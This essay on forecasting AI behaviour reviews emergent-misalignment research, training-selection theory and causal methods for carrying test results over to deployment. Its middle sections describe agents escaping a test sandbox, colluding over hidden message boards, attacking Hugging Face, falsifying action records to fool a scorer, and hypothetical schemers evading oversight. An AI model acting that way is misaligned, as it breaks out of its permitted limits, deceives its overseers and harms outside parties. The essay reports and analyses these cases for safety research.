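*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), proposed a mechanism by which fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice makes a model misbehave broadly. In this account, the model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, because text in their style makes the bad answers more probable. That tendency then affects its answers on other subjects too.

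"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the model with each. The most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. These two results are much stronger evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment than a correlation would be.

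In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. They traced the features back to a sample of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation would suggest.

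The most useful result for forecasting comes from mixing good and bad training data. Wang and colleagues found misalignment in their tests when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but with code they found it only when three quarters was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of either dataset was bad, although the tests still showed 0% misalignment. This looks like a tendency in Bhaskar's sense, present before it has any visible effect. A hospital fine-tuning its assistant on 6,000 old replies, 300 of them bad, would learn something from that feature that the usual tests would miss, but not that the assistant was about to harm anyone, since Wang and colleagues saw no misaligned behaviour at 5%. Their bad advice was also synthetic, and data written by people produced broad misalignment only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly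 misaligned to begin with.

#### A rival explanation

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes the persona account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models tended to misbehave less on prompts that were further from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between the paper's measure of distance and misbehaviour. If the model had simply switched to an evil character, misbehaviour shouldn't depend so heavily on distance. In models that were instructed to be evil instead of fine-tuned, the average correlation was only −0.08. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

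That average covers correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so the contrast is less clear than it looks. The −0.73 also comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes distance look more informative than it would be for a single prompt. A persona could also become more active on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, so both explanations may be partly right. Distance could indicate where misbehaviour will appear, while the features help produce it.

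Other results in the same paper are harder to reconcile with one universal mechanism. Changing only the format of the fine-tuning data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The researchers also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Removing it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. A developer who relied on the first direction as a general remedy would have wrongly predicted a decrease in misalignment.

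The distance measure also fails on small changes. Appending a few random word fragments to a question didn't change its meaning but changed the misbehaviour scores a great deal, and distance hardly correlated with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12). A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores correlated better (0.53 to 0.75). But fitting it requires the fine-tuned model, so developers can't use it to predict misbehaviour before fine-tuning begins.

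#### Triggers and masks

A forecaster trying to predict the effect today could at least name some triggers, including the kind of training data and the length of training. Wang and colleagues saw more misalignment after training on bad advice than on insecure code, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% in three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in seven runs, and in five of them they could have avoided it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the skill they were training.

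Removing the visible effect may leave the tendency in place. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but the model given that advice remained more likely to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem until a certain context triggers it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked the same questions plainly and inside a programming template. A hospital that tested only plain questions might therefore mistake removing the trigger for removing the mechanism.

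Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, they had questions that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Interpretability can now support some forecasts about a known kind of misbehaviour in a model whose activations can be inspected, but researchers have not yet shown that it can find an unknown kind in advance.

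### What training rewards

Another way to predict a model's tendencies is to ask what its training selected for. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model for this in 2025. Training strengthens the patterns in a model's computation that led to well-scored actions, so the patterns most likely to drive a deployed model are those whose actions in training led to their being strengthened. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes three candidate patterns that all produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose the developer of the hospital's assistant trained it on patients' ratings, and a new tool later lets it edit the file that stores them.

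| Candidate | What it pursues | Likely behaviour with the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A set of habits that scored well in training, such as flattery | Keeps flattering patients and probably leaves the file alone |
| Fitness-seeker | High scores, or being selected, as an end in itself | Edits the file if it can |
| Schemer | Long-term power, with good scores as a means | Leaves the file alone if editing it would attract attention, and weakens oversight when that seems likely to succeed |

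The director can't use ratings from training to choose among these candidates, so her forecast depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose the chance that the assistant edits the file is 1% for a kludge, 50% for a fitness-seeker and 5% for a schemer. Someone who gives the three candidates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% should forecast a 16% chance of tampering, while someone who gives them 90%, 8% and 2% should forecast 5%. These forecasts would move closer together only if both people saw the assistant in a situation where the candidates behave differently, such as a trial with a dummy file, and a schemer that recognised the trial might pass it.

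The follow-up therefore separates reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend) from the motive behind it. An AI that hacks its tests out of habit is unlikely to carry out elaborate plans of a kind it never met in training, but a capable reward-seeker might. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out a possibly dominant influence, the AI's own reflection and deliberation. It adds that motives may change during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and ways to communicate with one another.

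### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer when some of them broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On August 26, OpenAI published a report on the incident (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published another. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

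A forecaster who expected agents to pursue a high score would have been broadly right. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. By then, this forecast needed no special insight, because METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

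The same tendency was a poor guide to almost everything else. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, but about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. She had also assumed that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to get those and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

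They did so because they mistakenly assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so someone who knew exactly how OpenAI calculated the score would have predicted that the agents would submit their answers and stop. The tendency depended on what the agents assumed about the scorer, and no description of the real scoring rule would include that assumption.

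The agents' cooperation is even harder to derive from score-seeking. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". The behavioural selection model allows for such an inclination, but it doesn't follow from any of the model's three standard candidates. A kludge shouldn't sustain ambitious projects over several days, a fitness-seeker shouldn't give up its own score, and a schemer should have taken more care to hide from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, but in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automatic scorer.

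Context evidently mattered a great deal. Only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined. That doesn't show that reading the board caused them to join, because agents usually found it while looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks, and those agents may have been more willing from the start. Still, someone at OpenAI could have made a better forecast without considering motives, because agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, according to OpenAI.

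### Mechanisms fitted afterwards

Score-seeking can be adjusted to explain each new finding about the agents, so it gives a forecaster no reason to expect one outcome over another next time. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's first account, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, and score-seeking explained that well. A month later METR found a different purpose, which score-seeking also explained. It can even explain the agents that gave up their own chances, if one now says that they were seeking the group's score. A reader's comment under Cotra's essay suggests that communicating and hiding information were simply useful ways to complete the task. This is a reasonable reading of most of the messages, but it doesn't account for the agents that volunteered and whose own runs ended early.

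Research on model internals carries a similar risk because it searches through so many candidates. Suppose none of the 1,000 features Wang and colleagues tried had any real effect, and each had a 1% chance of passing their steering test by luck. About ten would still have passed, which is the number they finally kept. But luck probably doesn't explain the toxic persona feature, because it worked in both directions and across several misaligned models, and Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in models from other developers. Studies like Vetter and colleagues', on models that played no part in the original search, are more useful to a forecaster than a more detailed explanation of the first model.

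METR has called on companies to log such incidents and, for the worst ones, to investigate the agents' motives and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigation did not cover how those motives arose, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether training had rewarded agents for helping one another. Testers could learn something about this without the training records by giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment where cheating could raise only other agents' scores. They would write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. If the agents sought only their own scores, for example, they should not cheat.

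## Carrying a test result over to deployment

Giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment would show how they behave in that environment. A company would still have to work out whether the result applies in its own offices, and a hospital that has tried its assistant on volunteers has the same problem. Researchers call a result externally valid if it holds beyond the setting of the study. For AI systems, Mukundan and colleagues take this to mean that it holds for the people, circumstances, times and workflows involved when an institution uses the system. One of their examples is a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It closely matched the judgement of ophthalmologists, which is good evidence that it can detect the disease in such photographs. A clinic that wants to use it to decide whom to refer needs further evidence, because its patients and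 the quality of its images may differ from those in the study.

### Marking where two settings differ

Transport means using a causal result found in one population or setting to calculate the result in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when this is legitimate. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that methodologists had long lists of "threats" to external validity but rarely stated the assumptions under which a result carries over. They suspect that researchers prefer listing threats because it looks prudent, whereas stating an assumption invites attack.

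Suppose the hospital runs a pilot that randomly assigns volunteers to the assistant or to a nurse by phone. A harmful error is advice that would endanger a patient who followed it. The assistant makes harmful errors with 1% of expert users, who have long experience with chat assistants, and with 10% of novices. Experts make up 80% of the volunteers but only 30% of the patients who will use the assistant after its release.

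Pearl and Bareinboim's method starts with a causal diagram that fits both the test and deployment. The forecaster then adds a marker, S, with an arrow into every variable that may arise differently in the two settings.

```
[S] ---> Z  (expertise)
          \
           v
 X ------> Y
(assistant  (harmful
 or nurse)   error)
```

Here S points only to expertise, because the pilot attracted an unusual mix of people. The most important assumption is that no arrow runs from S to Y, meaning that a novice in the pilot and a novice in deployment run the same risk. A forecaster who cautiously drew an arrow from S to every variable would be allowing that the two settings might share no mechanism, and could then carry nothing over from the pilot.

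If the diagram is right, the forecaster can reweight the pilot's results:

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z).

The star marks deployment, and do(x) means that someone sets X to x instead of observing it. Like the hospital's equation for overall accuracy, the formula takes the risk for each group z from the pilot and weights it by that group's share in deployment. It is valid if z describes people before they receive the treatment and if, once x is set, y has the same distribution within each group z in the pilot and in deployment.

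In the pilot, the rate of harmful errors is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. In deployment it is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%, or 730 harmful errors among 10,000 patients instead of 280. If the nurses make harmful errors with 4% of patients of either kind, the assistant is safer than they are in the pilot but more dangerous in deployment. The assistant and the nurses are equally safe when two thirds of the users are experts.

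The director has to be careful about whose expertise she counts. Pearl and Bareinboim show that a forecaster predicting a treatment's effect on a fixed population can ignore differences that affect only who receives it. But the patients who choose to use the assistant are a different population from the hospital's patients as a whole, and probably include a larger share of experts.

### When nobody has measured expertise

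If the pilot recorded only the overall rate of 2.8%, the staff can't tell how much worse novices fare. Rates of 2% for experts and 6% for novices would also have produced 2.8%, but would imply 4.8% in deployment. If the pilot recorded expertise but nobody knows how common it is among future users, the staff can conclude only that the rate will be between 1% and 10%.

The staff might use age as a stand-in for experience with chat assistants, since younger people tend to have more of it. Suppose the figures are as follows.

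| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pilot volunteers | 75% | 25% |
| Experts among these volunteers | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful errors in the pilot | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Share of users in deployment | 25% | 75% |
| Experts among these users | 60% | 20% |

Reweighting by age raises the forecast to 0.25 × 1.9% + 0.75 × 5.5% = 4.6%, which removes less than half of the error. The true figure is 7.3%. The forecast is still too low because people who volunteer to try new software know more about it than others of the same age.

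Adjusting for a stand-in variable can also make a correct result wrong. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York. People's response depends on their age, but the researchers have recorded only language proficiency, which differs between the cities. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but acquire the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. Both explanations fit the recorded data, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ before they decide whether to adjust the result.

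The formula also needs changing when the treatment affects z. Suppose the staff want to reweight by the share of full messages, and half of the emails patients now send the hospital describe their symptoms fully. This share is the wrong weight because the assistant's screen may encourage patients to write more. The staff need the share of full messages among those patients write to the assistant. They can get this from the first weeks of use if nothing else influences both who uses the assistant and how fully people write.

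### Changes within the groups

Suppose that the pilot's novices tried the assistant on quiet afternoons, but many real patients write at night and in pain, which raises the error rate for novices to 15%. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 15% = 10.8%, but reweighting by expertise would still give a forecast of 7.3%. On the diagram, S now has an arrow to Y. The staff could correct the forecast by adding pain to z, but only if the pilot had included enough patients in pain to estimate their error rate.

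Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that this kind of reweighting deals only with differences in the mix of people. It assumes that a given characteristic changes the effect by the same amount in both places. Using the assistant instead of a nurse changes the risk of a harmful error by

β + γW

percentage points, where W is the share of novices, β is the effect on experts (1 − 4 = −3) and γ is how much worse the effect is for novices (9). With W = 0.2 the assistant lowers the risk by 1.2 points, and with W = 0.7 it raises it by 3.3. The staff can find W with a questionnaire, but a questionnaire won't show whether γ is still 9 or has become 14.

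Sometimes even the direction of an effect changes from one setting to another. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. An economist who applied the first school's result to the second, adjusting only for the number of pupils taking the lessons, would wrongly predict a benefit.

### The extrapolator's circle

The hospital could count novices' harmful errors after release to check whether their risk is the same as in the pilot. But if it could do that, it could count harmful errors among all its users and would no longer need the pilot. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Forecasters extrapolate because they can't study the target fully, but justifying the extrapolation seems to require the knowledge they lack.

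In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book prompted by problems in research on language models, Trott explains the problem with assuming that results carry over unless there is a known reason why they shouldn't. The less a researcher knows about either setting, the fewer differences they will be aware of, so ignorance would make extrapolation easier to justify.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism step by step in the setting they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. A late stage that every influence on the outcome must pass through is a good one to compare, because any important difference at an earlier stage should show up there too.

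Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resemble. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice were very good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. The researchers concluded that rats were a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on humans.

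The hospital could use the same approach. Staff don't need to compare how the assistant gets from a patient's message to a reply, because the released model and system prompt are exact copies of those in the pilot. Researchers studying rats don't have this advantage. The patients' messages are the most likely difference. Staff could ask a few hundred people in the waiting room to type what they would tell the assistant, and check whether novices there leave out symptoms about as often as novices in the pilot did. If so, the 10% figure becomes more credible. Staff would still need the pilot, because this check doesn't measure harmful errors in the target.

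### Objections from medicine

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, are much less hopeful. They first object that people often misunderstand mechanisms or know only part of them. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, expecting this to reduce sudden deaths. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients on two of these drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on a placebo. If a drug can act by a route that nobody suspected, researchers can't be sure that they have found a stage through which every influence passes. The hospital's comparison of messages can miss an influence too. If a dangerous infection spreads in winter and patients don't mention its early signs, their messages will look the same as before even though the right advice has changed.

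Knowledge of mechanisms comes largely from tightly controlled laboratories, so it has to be extrapolated too. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down many drugs, including steroids, but in a clinical study it didn't produce the expected drop in steroid levels. Some treatments can even have the opposite of their intended effect, as when antidepressants deepen depression or epilepsy drugs cause seizures. A mechanism shared by two populations therefore may not have the same effect in both. These objections count against certainty, but a forecaster may be satisfied with a frequency. If a drug worsens 3% of cases in one population, that rate can still be a useful guide to the next.

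Howick and colleagues also deny that Steel escapes the circle. They argue that comparing metabolism in rats and humans required a study of human metabolism, which made the rat study redundant. This is their weakest objection because, as they point out, the human study used blood samples in a laboratory and didn't measure clinical outcomes. It therefore couldn't show on its own that aflatoxin gives people cancer. The rat study supplied the link between the damaged cells and the tumours.

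Khosrowi has a better reason for doubt, which is that a forecaster usually wants to know what a new measure will do where nobody has tried it. In the aflatoxin case, researchers were explaining cancers that had already developed in people who had eaten the poison. Suppose instead that free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do the same in another, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has a net, its statistics contain no information about how people there would use one. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. Their answers may be wrong or self-serving, but relying on them is better than hoping that the regions are alike. The hospital's waiting-room exercise provides this kind of evidence.

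Howick and colleagues accept that knowing the mechanism sometimes helps, particularly as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people's livers work less well, so doctors should have suspected the danger. One important difference is enough to cast doubt on an extrapolation, but justifying one requires confidence about every stage that could matter. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's account the best so far but thinks researchers may sometimes be able to extrapolate without tracing a process.

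An alternative is to introduce a treatment slowly and adjust it in response to what happens, which is fairly easy with software. If the hospital first released the assistant to 500 patients and had a nurse check every reply before the patient saw it, the staff would expect about 14 harmful errors at the pilot's rate and about 37 at the reweighted rate, a large enough difference to notice. They would still have to extrapolate from these patients to later ones, because the first people to sign up are likely to be the most experienced.

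### Supporting factors

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright asks how a good study showing that a policy worked can support a prediction that it will work elsewhere. She argues that a cause rarely produces its effect without supporting factors, and that a study shows the cause worked where those factors were present. To predict success in a new place, a forecaster also needs evidence that the cause can play the same role there and that the supporting factors are present.

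Her example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave mothers advice and gave young children extra food. Severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months fell by at least a third. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no detectable effect. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household, so teaching mothers had less influence on what children ate. Families also used the extra food in place of other meals or gave it to other relatives. Mothers' control over their children's food had been a supporting factor in Tamil Nadu, and the Bangladeshi planners had apparently assumed that mothers had the same control in Bangladesh.

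Howick and colleagues reply that the missing factor is easy to name afterwards, and that acting on it could do harm. If officials had delivered the food directly to mothers, resentful husbands and mothers-in-law might have become abusive. The risk of harm is a good reason for caution in redesigning the project, but it doesn't undermine the more modest forecast that the Tamil Nadu result wouldn't recur. Howick and colleagues also predict the abuse by reasoning about how families work, which is the kind of reasoning they criticise.

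A supporting factor is especially easy to miss if everyone in a study had it. Suppose the hospital paid for taxis during the pilot, and 95% of the patients the assistant sent to the emergency department went. After release, the hospital stops paying for taxis. The formula now needs a result for patients without transport, but the pilot included no such patients, and reweighting can't create that result. The staff could discover the problem only by tracing each patient's steps from the advice to the arrival and asking what made each one possible.

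### Reading agents' logs

For AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, logs already provide much of the material for this exercise. A log records the agent's instructions, each action it took and the result, often its written reasoning, and how its final answer was graded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators who report only passes and failures can't know whether a score reflects real ability, whether that ability will be useful in practice, or whether the agent did something dangerous during the test.

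Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must help without breaking the airline's written policy. They examined 13 models and counted an agent as reliable on a task only if it succeeded in all five attempts. Using the logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was to be expected, because they first searched tasks that nearly every agent failed, and dropping hard tasks raises a score whether or not they are faulty. But they also checked the tasks by hand, and a separate review at Amazon agreed with them on 41 of the 50.

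The second finding bears more directly on transfer. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose real customers argue more than the simulated ones would therefore do much worse with GPT-4 Turbo than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suppose one agent gives in to 5% of customers who push and another to 20%. If a tenth of customers push, the agents break the policy in 0.5% and 2% of conversations. If half push, they break it in 2.5% and 10%. The transport formula applies here with pushing as z, which the evaluators could measure only because they had the conversations. Kirgis and colleagues also predict that some models would fail catastrophically with hostile customers, but thirteen tasks with simulated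 customers are weak evidence for that, and the models are no longer the newest.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected threats to external validity that other evaluators had found by examining agents' work.

| What evaluators found | What it means for deployment |
|---|---|
| Agents ran out of time or computing budget before finishing | Users who can spend more may get better results; in one set of hacking tests, performance kept improving up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) |
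| Pop-ups and the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs stopped web agents | The same obstacles will limit real use, however much the agents improve in other ways |
| Agents on hard science problems wrote useful checks of their own work but still failed | Ability may be growing before the score shows it |
| Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the bug fixes that passed a benchmark's tests | A pass overstates how much usable work the agent does |

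Logs can also show that a success depended on something that will be missing in deployment. Some coding agents fixed bugs by looking up the solution in a later version of the project, which they could access in the test environment. When a company asks an agent to fix a new bug, no later version exists. The leaked solution was what Cartwright calls a supporting factor, and it can't be detected from the score alone.

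Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on booking appointments in 500 runs with simulated patients, and it passes every run. The logs show that in 150 runs it booked the first free slot without asking whether the time was convenient, which did no harm because the simulated patients accepted every slot. If 20% of real patients would refuse the first slot, and the assistant skips the question equally often with them, 6% of bookings will be at a time the patient can't use. The staff found this weakness by comparing the test with deployment at a single step, as Steel recommends. They can also route every booking through the calendar program, so that they know where to look. Software designers can build such a stage, whereas researchers studying the liver have to discover one. However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident found ways to communicate that OpenAI hadn't intended.

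Nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators will have to use language models as readers, and those make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their figures partly support this. GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks that human reviewers had identified, but about a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. A model with that record can reduce how much people have to read, but they still have to check the tasks it flags. Kirgis and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs alone. If agents that looked at later versions of a project succeeded more often, evaluators should remove those versions and rerun the test to see how far the score falls.

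Test logs also cover only simulated patients, so the hospital needs logs from deployment, with names and medical details removed, to learn whether real patients refuse slots more often. It could collect these in the first week, long before it had seen enough missed appointments to judge the outcome directly.

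## Setting bounds when variables are hidden

Logs from deployment have gaps. Suppose the hospital stores a conversation only if the patient agrees, and 60% do. Doctors grade the stored sessions and find that the assistant failed in 3% of them, by giving advice that could have endangered the patient. The other patients may have refused because they were in a hurry, or because they were writing about something embarrassing or frightening. Nobody knows how the assistant did with them, but the overall failure rate still has to satisfy

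overall rate = 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × (rate in unlogged sessions).

The first term is 1.8%. The unknown rate can't be below 0% or above 100%, so the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 41.8%.

The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning into a method called partial identification, which finds the range of answers compatible with the data and stated assumptions when these don't determine a single answer. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, presents it to philosophers as a way to cope with several theories that fit the same evidence. The range here is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the sessions are missing. It is also "sharp", meaning nobody can justify a narrower one from these data alone.

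Waiting for more patients won't narrow the bounds. With a million sessions instead of ten thousand, the doctors would know the 3% more precisely, but 40% of the sessions would still be missing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) makes the same point about surveys: adding respondents doesn't help if the response rate stays the same. The hospital needs a different kind of data, or an assumption about the sessions it can't see.

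### What an assumption buys

If the staff assume that unlogged sessions fail at most three times as often as logged ones, their failure rate is at most 9%, and the upper limit falls from 41.8% to 1.8% + 0.4 × 9% = 5.4%.

| Assumption about unlogged sessions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 41.8% |
| They fail at most ten times as often as logged ones | 1.8% to 13.8% |
| They fail at most three times as often | 1.8% to 5.4% |
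| They fail at least as often, and at most three times as often | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| They fail equally often | 3.0% |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Hardly anyone could dispute the first row. The last row gives a single figure, but it relies on the assumption that patients who refuse storage are just like those who agree. Researchers make that assumption so routinely that Dominitz and Manski use it as their main example of "conventional certitude", a claim that people accept because everyone else does. The factor of three is also a guess unless the staff have a reason for it, such as data from an earlier month in which the hospital stored everything.

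Comparing two options is harder, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other one. Suppose 40% of patients use the assistant and 85% of them get the right care, while the other 60% phone a nurse and 75% of them get the right care. If everyone had used the assistant, between 34% and 94% would have got the right care. If everyone had phoned, the figure would have been between 45% and 85%. The assistant's effect is therefore between −51 and +49 percentage points. Without any data, the range would have been −100 to +100, so the data halve its width. But without further assumptions, a range of this kind always includes zero. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case limits for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative.

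A randomised trial avoids the problem if everyone takes the option they are assigned and nobody drops out. In most real trials, some people drop out or don't take their assigned option, which leaves researchers with a smaller version of the same problem.

### Sensitivity analysis

The staff can also work backwards from a decision. If the director will keep the assistant as long as fewer than 5% of all sessions fail, the unlogged sessions must fail less than (5 − 1.8) / 0.4 = 8% of the time. She then has to judge whether the unlogged failure rate could plausibly reach 8%, rather than defend a factor of three.

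Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. It began with research on smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but critics suggested that some hidden trait, perhaps genetic, made people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smoking itself had no effect, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of one that was.

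A more general rule covers both of the hidden cause's associations. If it is at most *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most *b*, it can inflate the ratio of the two groups' risks by a factor of at most

ab / (a + b − 1).

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a single summary number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that both associations would need, if they were equal, for a hidden cause to explain away the whole result after allowing for everything the researchers measured. Setting *a* equal to *b* in the rule and solving gives

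E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the observed risk ratio. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) works through a risk ratio of 3.6, for which the E-value is 6.66.

The earlier example of medical knowledge shows how this works when the answer is known. In the hospital's records, 46% of patients who wrote partial messages failed to get the right care, compared with 24% of those who wrote full ones. The risk ratio is 1.92 and the E-value is 3.2. The hidden cause, lack of medical knowledge, was four times as common among patients who wrote partial messages (80% against 20%) and at most doubled the risk. It could therefore have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 4 × 2 / 5 = 1.6, which leaves a real ratio of at least 1.2. The true risks were 40% and 30%, a ratio of 1.33. Knowing those two limits on the hidden cause would have been enough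 to conclude that partial messages do some harm, without measuring any patient's knowledge.

In Paul Rosenbaum's method, researchers compare pairs of people who are similar on every measured variable, and assume that a hidden cause could make one person's odds of having received the treatment up to Γ times the other's. Suppose the staff pair each user of the assistant with a similar patient who phoned a nurse, and find 100 pairs in which exactly one person came to harm. In 70 of those pairs, the assistant's user was the one harmed. Assuming the assistant made no difference, the staff would expect about 50 if nothing hidden affected who used it, so 70 would be very surprising. It would still be surprising with Γ = 1.5, but with Γ = 2 they would expect up to 67, so 70 would be unremarkable.

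None of these numbers measures how likely such a cause is. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes calculating the probability that hidden confounding exceeds the threshold. That would be more useful to the director, but it requires a starting probability for how strong hidden causes tend to be. Dominitz and Manski object to a similar proposal for missing survey answers because researchers commonly have little basis for choosing a starting probability. They are right where nobody has studied comparable cases, but a hospital that had measured the effect of medical knowledge in three earlier pilots would have some basis for choosing one.

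### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

The same method applies to an AI's choices. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind ask what an observer can infer about an AI's decisions in a new setting after seeing only its past decisions and their results. They assume the AI acts as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings, its "world model", and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The observer sees the scores but not the world model.

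An AI is grounded in a setting if its world model gives the correct probabilities there for every recorded variable after each possible decision. The preference gap between decisions d and d\* is the expected utility of d minus that of d\* in the new setting, according to the AI's world model. If the gap is positive in every world model that fits the observations, the AI will not choose d\*. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With two possible decisions, the definitions are equivalent.

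#### The medical AI

In the main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient is in one of five equally likely hidden states. The state determines the patient's blood pressure (recorded as 0 or 1) and whether each treatment works.

| Hidden state | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
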